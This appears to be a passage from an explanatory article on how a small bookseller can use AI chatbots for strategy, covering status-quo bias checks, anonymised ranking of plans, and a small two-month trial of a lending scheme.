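An easy check, suggested by the policy study, is to ask the question both ways. She can ask whether to introduce a lending scheme, then open a new conversation, describe the scheme as already running and ask whether to end it. If the model advises against both changes, its advice reflects what is already in place more than the merits of lending. The researchers used this comparison to measure the bias, but whether it leads people to better decisions is unknown. Wynes recommends the simpler step of asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new, but the university's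 account includes no test of that either.

When a model recommends doing both options, the Duisburg-Essen summary advises treating the answer as a warning sign and asking for a separate analysis of each option's risks and benefits. This advice is sensible for a small shop, which seldom has the money to do two things properly, but it is also untested.

A model can also help rank the plans, and the venture tournament is direct evidence that some models do this kind of task well. It would be safer to remove any sign of who wrote each plan and to have a different company's model do the ranking. Even so, a model trained on the same text as the planner may share its blind spots, and the tournament didn't examine that risk.

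Making part of the plan checkable is the advice with the best support from other fields, since models have done their most original work where a checker could reject their mistakes. The bookseller can't test a year's strategy in a week, but she could offer the lending scheme to thirty regular customers for two months and decide beforehand how many paying members would justify continuing it. If too few pay, she will have lost some shelf space and a little money, but will still have time to try another plan before the Christmas order.
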